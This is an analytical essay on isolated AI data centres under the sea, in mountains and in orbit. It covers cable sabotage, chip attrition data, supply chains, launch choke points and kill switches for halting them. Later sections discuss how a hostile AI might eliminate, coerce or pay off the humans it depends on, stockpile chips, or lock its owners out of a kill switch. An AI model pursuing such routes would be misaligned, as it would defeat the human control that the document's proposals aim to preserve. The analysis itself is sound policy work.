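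An attacker may not need to go near an underwater data centre to disable it, because its electricity and data connection normally come through a cable from the shore. If the cable breaks, the computers lose both, whereas a satellite makes its own power. In February 2023, the two cables linking Taiwan to its Matsu islands broke within a week of each other, and the islands' roughly 14,000 residents had only very limited internet for nearly two months. Taiwanese officials suspected two Chinese ships but didn't establish that anyone had cut the cables on purpose. Anchors and fishing gear break cables every year, so a saboteur can easily pass off a deliberate break as an accident. An operator can lay several cables by different routes, but they all have to come ashore somewhere, and hundreds of kilometres of seabed are harder to guard than a fenced site on land.

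Researchers from the University of Florida and Japan's University of Electro-Communications reported in 2024 that sound played underwater could disrupt hard disks in a submerged enclosure. A hard disk reads and writes data with a tiny arm that floats just above a spinning platter. Vibration can push the arm off its track, making the disk slow down or stop responding. Keeping copies on several disks didn't necessarily help, because the same sound could affect them all.

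The finding matters less for an AI site than it might appear to. The researchers attacked small test enclosures at short range, not a full-sized data centre. Solid-state drives store data on chips and have no moving arm to disturb. An operator could keep the model's weights on those and use hard disks only for bulk data that the AI doesn't need from minute to minute. The operator could also cushion the disks or listen for unusual noise. Better drives wouldn't stop a broken cable from cutting power to the whole site.

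## How long could it run with nobody to repair it?

A site that saboteurs can't reach may be just as hard for repair crews to reach. Its chips, pumps and power supplies will wear out, so the operator needs to know how long it could run before too many fail. The best experiment on sealed, unattended computers is Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran them in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney.

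### Two years in a sealed cylinder

The cylinder was 12.2 metres long, about the size of a shipping container, and held 864 of Microsoft's standard servers in 12 racks. According to Microsoft, the engineers filled it with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure and ran it on 240 kilowatts from Orkney's electricity grid. They lowered it in June 2018, planning for up to five years without maintenance, and raised it in July 2020.

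Six of 855 servers failed during 25 months and eight days under water, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. Microsoft ran another 135 servers in an ordinary data centre on land for comparison, and eight of those failed. The failure rates were therefore 0.7 per cent under water and 5.9 per cent on land, which fits Microsoft's statement that the underwater rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. The BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* put the underwater failures at eight, which would make the ratio closer to one-sixth. On either count, the difference is too large to be luck, because only about one of the 135 servers on land would have failed at the underwater rate.

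Microsoft's team suspected that the equipment failed less often mainly because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and nobody was inside to bump anything. DCD reports that the company also credited the steady temperature outside. The experiment changed all these conditions together, so we can't tell from the failure counts how much each one helped. None of them requires an ocean, though. An operator could fill a sealed hall inside a mountain with nitrogen and keep people out.

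The result is much weaker evidence about AI chips under heavy load. Natick's servers used about 280 watts each, while a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can use around 10 kilowatts. The cylinder's racks averaged 20 kilowatts, a fifth of what a rack of modern AI chips may need. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used the servers for separate jobs, so one failure didn't stop everyone else's work. The test also ended after less than half the planned five years, before aging could have had much effect.

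Microsoft planned to leave the servers unattended for about five years at a time, switching off any that failed early and then replacing all of them. Lowering or raising the cylinder took a full day and required unusually calm seas and a barge with robots and winches.

Microsoft has since ended the underwater work. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD that the project had worked and the company would apply the lessons elsewhere, but that its research was now "more focused", so the reason was probably commercial. A commentator quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought servicing would have been a serious obstacle, since people already complain about working on servers in tanks on dry land.

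### How often AI chips fail

Meta's record from training its Llama 3 language model is better evidence about AI chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware problems for about 78 per cent of these stops.

Forethought used this record to estimate chip attrition, the share of a site's AI chips that fail in a given time without anyone replacing them, at about 9 per cent a year. Meta attributed 58.7 per cent of the unexpected stops, or about 246, to the chips and their memory. If each of those stops meant one failed chip, 1.5 per cent of the 16,384 chips failed in 54 days, which is about 10 per cent a year. Forethought's estimate implies about 218 failed chips over the same period, so it is about right if one in nine of the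 faults was too minor to count as a chip failure.

But a fault that stops training doesn't always ruin the chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures. In a smaller study, with 256 chips, the share was 73 per cent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, lists fault codes, some of which engineers can clear by restarting the program and others by resetting the chip or rebooting its server. They could do all of this remotely if they still had a link to the site. If most of Meta's chip faults could be fixed in these ways, true attrition was well below 9 per cent.

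Another error makes the estimate of chip attrition too low. AI servers usually hold eight chips, and a broken circuit board or power supply can disable all eight. If one per cent of servers fail permanently each year for such reasons, annual chip attrition rises by about one percentage point.

Meta's more recent figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The table, which assumes eight chips to a server, compares that rate with three other records, including one for an older Meta model, OPT-175B, reported in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

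| Training cluster | Chips | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 13.8 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 |
| Meta, the job in Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 |
| Lablup's cluster, late 2025 | 504 B200s | 4.9 |

Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, 214 came from the chips or their memory. At an overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, that is about 3.3 faults a year for every 100 chips. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal connections. Some of those devices were also AI chips, and including all 122 would raise the figure to 5.2. So for a company with Meta's experience, a rate of 3 to 5 per cent a year looks more realistic than 9. Part of the improvement came from quickly taking faulty chips out of service, which prevents repeated interruptions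 but still leaves the site with fewer working chips.

Other operators have done worse. Lablup's 17 failures in 55 days are too few to give a reliable rate, but they don't suggest that newer chips fail less often. *Leto* cites a finding that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 as on the older A100, perhaps because the H100 has more memory. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that the vendor had to repair many of the faults.

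New hardware also tends to be unreliable until engineers learn its weaknesses. On one cluster of about 2,000 new AI chips, the longest a large job ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, according to *SIGMA* (2025). Repairs there had to wait for an outside servicing company. An operator would do well to run its chips for several months somewhere accessible before sealing them in.

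### Five years and ten years

If 9 per cent of the working chips fail each year, 91 per cent survive the first year and 91 per cent of those survive the second. After five years, 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent, are left. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates, up to double Forethought's.

| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
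| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 18% | 37% | 14% | 3.5 years |

These calculations are based on a constant failure rate. Electronics often fail more when very new and when old, and a 54-day record can't show what happens in the eighth year.

Because 38 per cent of the chips die in five years, Forethought adds 38 per cent to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. A data centre on the ground also has to buy replacement chips, but it can put them into the same racks, with the same power supply and cooling. In orbit, a dead chip's share of the solar panels, radiators and structure goes unused, and the replacement chip needs a new set.

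That is a fair estimate for an owner who launches replacements as chips fail. Holding capacity steady would mean replacing 9 per cent of the chips a year, or 36 to 45 per cent over five years, depending on whether the owner replaces the last year's losses. An owner who could never send more chips would need a larger reserve of about 60 per cent, starting with about 16,000 chips to have 10,000 working at the end of the fifth year.

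### The same chips in orbit

Forethought's 9 per cent rate comes from a building on the ground. Forethought says in one place that the figure allows for latch-up, a short circuit that a stray particle can trigger inside a chip, but elsewhere that its model leaves out chips lost to radiation damage. It acknowledges that the true rate in orbit is unknown and could be much worse. Dust and damp would cause less trouble there, but radiation would cause more, as would repeated heating and cooling in some orbits.

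The radiation tests so far are encouraging about cumulative damage. In Google's test, memory problems began at 2,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Behind 10 millimetres of aluminium at an altitude of 550 kilometres, a chip would absorb about 150 rads a year, so it would still be below that level after ten years. Forethought also cites a NASA test in which Nvidia chips took 6,000 rads without permanent failure. But at 800 kilometres, a chip would absorb 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year and could reach the level at which the memory problems began within two years.

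Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* rightly objects that Google used protons of a single energy, whereas satellites meet many kinds of particles over a wide range of energies. The H100 that Starcloud put in orbit is a more realistic test, but it is one chip. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, it would have a 62 per cent chance of lasting five years, so engineers would learn very little from its survival about the failure rate of thousands of chips.

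Radiation can also change stored data without damaging the chip. Forethought estimates that it would flip hundreds of bits a day in an H100 in low orbit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Error-correcting memory stores about 12.5 per cent more bits, which let the chip find and repair a single flipped bit by itself. Big Think is therefore wrong, for most memory errors, to argue that nobody could detect them without a second or third system to check against. Breakthrough Journal recommends three copies of every chip, which would roughly triple the cost. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch mistakes in the chip's calculations, so the extra copies might be justified for a system that controls weapons, but they seem excessive for one that answers ordinary questions.

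Forethought expects between 0.01 and 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year. Across 16,384 chips, that is between one every two days and one every five hours. A system answering questions could reload the damaged data and continue. A training run as large as Llama 3's would have to handle these errors in addition to the kinds of faults Llama 3's run had on the ground.

### Answering questions and training models

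Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each copy of its model needs eight, so it can run 1,250 copies at first. If it lost 9 per cent of its remaining chips each year, it would have enough for 780 copies after five years and 486 after ten. The AI would still work, but users would wait longer or the operator would have to turn some of them away.

This gradual decline depends on software that can work around dead chips. The eight chips running a copy normally sit in the same server, where they can exchange data fastest. If the software could use only servers with all eight chips working, 47 per cent of the servers would be usable after one year (0.91⁸). After five years, fewer than 30 of the 1,250 would still be usable.

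*FailSafe* (2025) is about running a model on seven chips after the eighth has died. Some of the work divides easily among seven. But one part of the Llama model it considers comes in eight equal pieces, so one chip has to process two while the others wait, which can make that part take twice as long. A slower server is still far better than losing the seven working chips too.

Hardware failures disrupt training much more. Thousands of chips work on the same step and wait for one another before starting the next, so one failure can stop them all. A chip that slows down is nearly as bad. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, which found that slow components affected 59 per cent of large training jobs and delayed them by about a third on average.

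The problem gets worse as the number of chips grows. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting it could take 10 minutes, leaving 8 minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, for useful work. They therefore split the chips into groups of thousands, each with its own copy of the model and share of the training data. The groups regularly combine their updates to the model's weights. When a chip fails, its group stops while the others carry on. The stopped group later copies the current weights from the others and rejoins.

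In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the pause after a failure to 3 minutes, which would raise useful training time to 80 per cent. The researchers used only 256 chips to test whether the missing groups harmed the model, then extrapolated. They found no significant effect on its final quality.

The method still relies on spare hardware, because the group that stopped needs a working chip to replace the failed one. Meta keeps some chips on standby for this. An isolated site could do the same until its spares ran out, and then it would have to rearrange the remaining chips into smaller or fewer groups.

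Unattended software also has trouble with faults that give no obvious sign. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 37 interruptions came from corrupted numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that each took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous. Meta has since built tools that find such servers by running the same training steps repeatedly and comparing the results, but people still had to work out what had gone wrong. In Lablup's cluster, only four of twelve series of automatic restart attempts ended with the job running again.

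### Parts that everything depends on

If the site with 10,000 chips lost 9 per cent of them a year and nothing else failed, it would take about 75 years to get down to eight, the number it needs to run one copy of its model. A failure in something the chips share would almost certainly stop it long before that.

Pumps are an obvious example because they have moving parts. If a pump has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, a site with one pump has a 23 per cent chance of losing its cooling within five years. With three pumps, any one of which could do the whole job, the chance of losing all three is about 1 per cent within five years and 6 per cent within ten. Engineers can do the same with power converters by using many small ones and installing more than they need.

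Salpekar and colleagues counted only two interruptions from cooling problems. But technicians maintain Meta's cooling equipment, so the count doesn't show how long it would last without them.

Network switches connect the chips, and losing one can cut off a group of healthy servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051 per cent of the switches closest to the servers crash or have a critical error each month. That adds up to about 3 per cent in five years, although a restart would fix some of these faults. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so the server stays connected if one of them fails.

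Duplicates help much less if they share a flaw. In Meta's recent training job, a bug in the built-in software of some solid-state drives made them stop accepting new data. A second drive of the same model would have had the same bug. An operator could buy each important part from two manufacturers, but this costs more and makes testing harder. The operator could also divide the site into modules, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that a broken pump would stop only one module. Dividing the site would make training harder, as it does with thousands of satellites, each of which is already a separate module.

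Satellites have additional parts that wear out. Starlink's thrusters, which keep its satellites at the right height, are rated for five years. Forethought attributes about 20 per cent of spacecraft failures to the systems that control which way a spacecraft points. It also expects the cheap silicon solar panels it recommends to lose 8 per cent of their power a year, leaving 66 per cent after five years. Its designs therefore start with panels about 50 per cent larger than the chips need. Slightly smaller panels might be enough, since some chips will have failed by then.

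### Robots and spare chips

A robot that could swap failed parts would greatly change these calculations, but few operators seem close to relying on one. When DCD asked Walsh whether Microsoft might run data centres without people, she said the company was looking at robots mainly to move heavy new servers, and that it still needed people. Moving a server is easier than repairing one. A repair robot would have to disconnect cooling hoses and cables without damaging them, fit the new part, and deal with whatever had leaked or jammed. If it broke down, the site would need another robot to repair it.

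Repairs in space are rarer still. Space Shuttle astronauts fitted new optics to the Hubble telescope in 1993, but very few satellites have been serviced since the Shuttle programme ended, according to Big Think. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with an ageing communications satellite, Intelsat 901, and took over its propulsion, which kept it in use for several more years without anyone opening it. Replacing one chip among thousands inside a satellite would be much more delicate.

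The operator can get some of the benefit without a robot by installing spare chips in advance, connected but switched off, and turning them on as others fail. If chips don't deteriorate while they are off, a site that wants 10,000 working chips for five years needs about 4,500 spares at 9 per cent annual attrition. If it ran the spares from the start, it would need 6,000. The spares would take up rack space but need no extra power or cooling, because each would replace a dead chip. Lablup's cluster already works this way on a small scale, with 3 of its 63 servers in reserve.

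### Falling behind

Even a site that lost no chips would fall behind its competitors. According to Forethought, new chips do 5 to 10 times as much work for the same electricity every few years. If the isolated site has 62 per cent of its chips left after five years, and a rival with the same power supply has replaced its chips once with ones that perform five times as well, the site will have about 12 per cent of the rival's computing power. If the new chips perform ten times as well, it will have about 6 per cent.

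Companies have little reason to build computers that last much longer than five years. Microsoft chose that interval for refilling its cylinders with new computers, and Forethought assumes the same figure for satellites. Breakthrough Journal gives only two to three years for chips used heavily in training. An operator that wanted twenty years of service could choose sturdier parts and run the chips more gently, but it would be paying for years in which the machine was badly out of date.

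How long the machine stays useful depends on the AI's job. A system with a fixed task, such as checking radar data for incoming missiles, might do it just as well in its tenth year. But a government that isolates its most powerful AI to stay ahead of other countries would probably find the machine outclassed while most of its chips were still working. Better software can make old chips more useful, but only if the operator can still send it and the new model fits in their memory.

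## What must still come from outside?

If deliveries can still get through, the operator of an isolated site can send in new chips and software to slow its decline relative to rivals. The site needs power, cooling and instructions more urgently. The machine stops within minutes if it loses power or cooling, and without new instructions it can only carry on with the last task it was given.

### What the site uses up

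An isolated AI needs energy or fuel, coolant, spare chips, software fixes, fresh data and instructions. The table compares a mountain site with its own reactor, a seabed site with a power cable, and a data centre in orbit. It groups fixes, data and instructions because they come from the operator by the same route. The times are rough estimates.

| Site | Need | Supplier | How long stocks could last | Where someone could cut the supply |
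|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | Energy | Uranium enrichers and fuel makers | Up to two years per refuelling, a decade or more with stored fuel | Fuel factories, the road in |
| Mountain | Coolant | A river, a lake or the sea | About a day at a small site, much less at a large one | Pipes, pumps, cooling towers |
| Mountain | Spare chips | Chip makers, mostly in East Asia | Five years or more with enough spares | Chip factories, export licences, the road in |
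| Mountain | Fixes, data, instructions | The operator | No stock possible for fixes or new data | Data cable, couriers, the operator's offices |
| Seabed | Energy | A power company on shore | Minutes to hours on batteries | The cable, its landing point, the grid |
| Seabed | Coolant | The sea | No limit, unless the inner pipes leak | Only at the site |
| Seabed | Spare chips | The same chip makers, then a ship | About five years | Chip factories, the port, the ship |
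| Seabed | Fixes, data, instructions | The operator | As for the mountain | The cable from the shore |
| Orbit | Energy | The Sun | No stock needed, though panels weaken | Only at the satellite |
| Orbit | Coolant | Nobody, since radiators send the heat into space | Until a leak | Only at the satellite |
| Orbit | Spare chips | The same chip makers, then a launch company | About five years | Chip factories, launch sites, launch licences |
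| Orbit | Fixes, data, instructions | The operator | As for the mountain | Control centres, ground stations, radio links |

Nuclear fuel is easy to store, but a site with its own reactor would probably need operators and refuelling crews long before it ran out of uranium. A reactor that generates a gigawatt of electricity uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, so a decade's supply would fit in one underground hall. Some American submarines carry enough fuel for about 33 years, although they use weapons-grade uranium and need far less power than a large AI site. But commercial reactors shut down every 18 to 24 months so that crews can change part of the fuel and inspect the equipment, and operators are on duty the rest of the time.

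An isolated site can run only until its first essential supply runs out. A site inside a mountain with ten years of fuel but one day of stored cooling water could run for only a day after an attack on its water pipes. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI programmes, a country with plenty of chips can likewise grow only until it runs short of water or electricity.

Software fixes can't be stockpiled, because nobody can fix a fault before it is found. The need for fresh data depends on the job. An AI that proves theorems could work for years with none, while one that watches for missiles needs a constant stream. Instructions take very little bandwidth, but the site needs a way to tell real ones from forgeries.

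### One chip's journey

Chips have the longest supply line of all. This is roughly how a replacement for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reaches an isolated site:

1. Nvidia designs the chip in Santa Clara, California, using design software that comes largely from two other Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence.
2. Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese, are the largest makers of the silicon wafers on which chips are built. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of it from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.
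3. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints the circuits in Tainan, Taiwan. The most demanding layers need a type of machine that only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells. Its mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. The whole process takes about three months.
4. SK Hynix, in South Korea, makes much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Samsung and the American company Micron are the main alternatives.
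5. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one package, mostly at plants in Taiwan.
6. A manufacturer such as Taiwan's Foxconn builds the packages into servers.
7. The operator tests the servers and sends them on by truck to the mountain, by ship to the seabed site, or to a satellite factory and then a launch pad.

A saboteur who can't reach a data centre on the Moon may still be able to reach the TSMC factories in Tainan that make its chips. ASML and TSMC have few substitutes, so damage at either would affect nearly every operator of advanced AI, but those with ordinary data centres could at least move working chips between buildings. TSMC started making Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025, but at first they had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

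Factories are also hard to replace because their workers know things that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, expects companies to train AI systems in this knowledge because it would be profitable.

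An attack on the chip supply works slowly, though, because most of the site's chips could still be working years after the last delivery. It would suit a rival who wanted to hold the site back over several years, but not one who needed to stop it this week. The supply can also end without an attack. Nvidia replaces its designs every year or two, so a site that needs a spare after eight years may find that nobody makes it any more.

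### Control moves to the launch pad

Every physical delivery to a data centre in orbit has to pass through a launch site. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in 2026 that this would change who has power over AI. On the ground, a county can refuse planning permission, a state can pass a law, and a power company can cut off the electricity. Once the chips are in orbit, most of that leverage is gone, and the rest belongs largely to the few places that can launch satellites and to two American agencies, the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches.

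The main launch site is Starbase in Texas, a company town of about 500 residents whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only rocket on course to launch AI satellites cheaply enough in large numbers, and puts the closest competitors three to five years behind. SpaceX is also building a rocket factory in Florida, so launches may not always depend on Texas. Leicht suggests that other democracies build their own launch sites. The best places, such as Norway, Scotland and New Zealand, have open sea to the north or south. More sites would weaken the choke point and also let companies look for the most lenient government.

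Leicht assumes that the engineering and the economics will work, which he admits is uncertain. If they do, the number of launches shows how strong the hold would be. He estimates that 250 launches would put a gigawatt of computing into orbit. If the satellites last five years, the owner would need 50 launches a year, about one a week, to maintain that gigawatt. Each launch would burn about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, by Forethought's figures.

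A government that grounded the rockets could therefore immediately stop a constellation from growing, but shrinking it would take years, much longer than shutting down a building by cutting its power. If the satellites' ages were evenly spread, a fifth would reach the end of their planned lives each year. Leicht accepts this limit and says governments would have more control over future launches than over chips already in orbit.

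He makes a similar point about ground stations. Losing them would be very bad for the owner, who could no longer sell much of the computing, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe for AI agents running on the satellites, because they would still have sunlight and could still talk to one another by laser.

That seems right for the first weeks. Over a longer period, the agents would also lose software repairs and the tracking data, mostly from ground radars, that satellites use to avoid debris. Even so, an authority that destroyed the antennas to stop a dangerous AI might only end its own contact with the machine. Leicht therefore wants a remote kill switch in place before the satellites are launched.

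Like the United States, China has leverage here. Leicht notes that China has a near-monopoly on making solar panels, which an orbital data centre needs in huge numbers. Chinese saboteurs on foot couldn't reach an American constellation, but China could delay its growth by refusing to export panels.

### Could an AI get rid of the people it needs?

Some people find this dependence reassuring. They argue that an AI that needs people for power, parts and repairs can't safely get rid of them or be truly out of their reach.

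AI Impacts, a research group, made the case for the first half of this argument in response to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a hostile AI kills everybody on Earth within the same second. The AI would then need to keep the power stations running and eventually make new chips. It might be clever enough to learn how, but it would need practice to be sure it could. People would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. An AI with long-term goals would therefore be taking a huge gamble if it killed everyone before it could replace them.

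The argument doesn't cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power, but acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide. Michael Vermeer of RAND and his colleagues reached a related conclusion in Scientific American, where they listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including the ability to carry on without human support.

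The second half of the argument is weaker, because an AI can need people without obeying them. A dictator depends on farmers for food, but no single farmer can give him orders. In an essay from January 2026, Cotra says AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. In the novel, Colossus kept control because it commanded nuclear missiles, even though it needed people to service them.

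Cotra counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to repair its own power stations and buildings, mine raw materials, make wafers and etch chips. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

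Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI would make them useful quickly. Lee points to hands, batteries and repair costs as obstacles. Six years ago, sidewalk delivery robots already worked well and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

However, an AI might not have to be self-sufficient from the first day. It could use existing stocks while it learned to make replacements. AI Impacts says AI chips last five to seven years, but some would last far longer. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, an AI that needed only one per cent of the world's chips would have enough for about 49 years. Stored fuel would also last longer with nobody left to use electricity for anything else.

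In one version of this reply, the AI needs no power grid. A human-level AI starts on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and each set they connect runs another copy of the AI.

That would avoid the problem of failing power stations, but it assumes that such an AI fits on one chip and that two robots could repair each other while building a third. A commenter on the AI Impacts post thought it overstated the difficulties because it included no attempt to solve them from the AI's side, but agreed that the AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to people for more than zero days. The disagreement is over how long, and no experiment has measured that.

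An AI could also find human helpers. Cotra and Lee imagine workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do at each step, so they wouldn't need to be experts. Lee expects this to be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would still take tens of millions of people, because the work is scattered. A mine in Chile that needs a person for the last one per cent of a job needs that person on site.

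Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going also takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to work out the number properly and track it as it falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of people it had threatened or won over. AI Impacts considers it much harder to control everyone the AI needs while they are spread around the world. But the helpers needn't know what they are helping. TSMC's employees already make the chips that AI runs on because TSMC pays them, and a hostile AI with money could also pay people to help it until somebody noticed where the money came from.

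### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots were improving quickly in 2026 but were still far from running a chip factory. Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ widely. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, gives one research firm's count of about 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. By either count, shipments had grown several-fold in a year. Most of the machines were still in labs and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

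The best example of robots doing routine work comes from a Chinese workshop that makes wheel bearings for cars. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoid robots there moved more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98 per cent. Each loading cycle took 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. If each part needed one cycle, one skilled worker could have done the robots' work for the year in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. At a 98 per cent success rate, the robots would also have failed about 1,200 times, and in a sealed site nobody would be there to deal with the failures.

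The robots first needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. According to the same report's forecast, harder jobs in car making, such as welding and fitting wiring, are at least eight years away.

Some of the new skills are closer to what an isolated AI would need. At an industrial fair in Shanghai in September 2026, one robot inserted optical modules, which connect servers to a network, and another plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* also reports that a Shanghai factory was already using the second system for memory cards. A mountain site might use such machines for simple part replacements within a few years, but these demonstrations don't show that robots could manage harder repairs.

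The robots would need their own supply chain. An operator that replaced its technicians with robots because it was worried about insiders would have to trust the robots' manufacturer. According to Liao's source, China accounts for 97 per cent of humanoid shipments. In late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts, citing national security and cybersecurity.

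In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast robots might multiply once AI was good enough to control them. He started from American government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. He then calculated how fast these industries could grow together if machines did all the work and used everything they made to build more machines. Total output could double in about a year, or in 20 months if half of it went to people instead.

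That growth would need AI that can do all human cognitive work, which Binder says current systems are not close to. It would also need several years of construction first, because few autonomous robots exist and power stations take time to build. He estimates that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in twenty. He says output could grow twenty-fold before workers ran short, so the remaining task would barely slow growth at first. But the dependence argument is about whether people can still stop the system, and the people doing that task may be able to halt the rest of the work. Cotra's worry about a small group of helpers applies here too, since those workers are a safeguard only if they are free to refuse.

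Binder's self-copying system is an entire industrial economy, with mines, factories and power stations, so it would not fit inside a mountain. An AI that relied on it instead of human suppliers would have to defend thousands of sites, most of them in the open. With anything like present technology, becoming self-sufficient would therefore make an AI easier to attack, even if its main computers stayed buried. Cotra thinks a very advanced AI might eventually run on microscopic machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon. That would remove the problem, but nobody has built anything like it.

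### The same routes for saboteurs and governments

A government can refuse a launch licence, withhold reactor fuel or ban chip exports. A saboteur can burn down the fuel factory or plant a fault in the chips before they ship. Both methods work because the site depends on outside supplies, so an operator who blocks a route for one usually blocks it for the other.

Stockpiles are the clearest example. Ten years of fuel and spare chips inside the mountain would protect the operator against a blockade, a war in Taiwan or a fire at a supplier, but would also let it ignore its own government for that long. The government could reduce that risk by letting the operator store plenty of chips and pumps while keeping most of the reactor fuel elsewhere under government guard. The site would then survive many kinds of accident and attack but still need official approval for each refuelling.

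Such a rule would take months to work. A reactor that had just refuelled could run for up to two years before the government's refusal had any effect, which is far too long if the AI is doing something dangerous today. The guards and fuel depot would also become targets for anyone who wanted to shut the site down without permission.

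## Can the owners still stop a machine that nobody can reach?

Rock, seawater and distance keep out owners as well as saboteurs. To be able to stop the machine, owners need a way through the barrier, such as a data cable, a radio link or a valve on an outside cooling pipe, and saboteurs may try to use it too.

Unlike rock, a cryptographic key can distinguish the owner from everyone else. Anyone can send the machine a command, but it ignores any command that isn't signed with the key. The owner's control then depends on keeping the key secret. A saboteur could command the machine without crossing the barrier by stealing the key or threatening the person who has it.

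The operator can limit the harm from a stolen key by giving the channel only one function. If a circuit can only cut power to the chips, a thief with its key can halt the AI but can't copy or alter the model weights. This design works well for an operator who mainly fears theft or tampering, but poorly for one who needs the AI to keep running through a war, because the enemy wants to halt it.

### When nobody can cut the power

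If a site buys electricity from the grid, the power company can shut it down without access to the machine. This wouldn't work on a mountain site with its own reactor, but somebody could still close its water pipes. A satellite has its own solar panels and radiators, so people on the ground have nothing to disconnect.

Leicht regards this as the loss of a last resort. On the ground, a government facing a runaway AI could send in troops, pour water on the chips or shut down the power stations. He imagines a government wanting to stop an AI in orbit because a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence has stopped obeying the government, or because the AI has stopped answering messages from Earth. American law would still apply to an American company's satellites, but an unprepared government would have to choose between court orders that the company might ignore and shooting the satellites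 down. It might do too little about a dangerous AI because the only effective measure was so destructive, or blow up valuable satellites over a minor fault.

If a company defied a court, the government could also arrest its executives, occupy its control centre and send the stop command from there. That would work as long as the satellites still accepted commands from the centre and somebody there could hand over the keys. It would fail in the second emergency if the AI had locked its owners out.

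Leicht wants a remote kill switch in place before launch, and suggests adapting the controls that people have proposed building into AI chips to enforce a treaty between the United States and China. He also wants governments to agree in advance on who may use the switch. On a satellite, it would make sense to put the switch in the flight computer, which runs separately from the AI chips and manages the batteries and solar panels. The flight computer could cut the chips' power while leaving the satellite able to steer around debris. The design would have to prevent the AI from reprogramming that computer.

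International radio rules already require every satellite to carry a device that lets its controllers silence its radio transmissions immediately by remote command. But the chips would keep running after the radio stopped transmitting, and the rule doesn't apply to lasers like those planned for SpaceX's Starmind.

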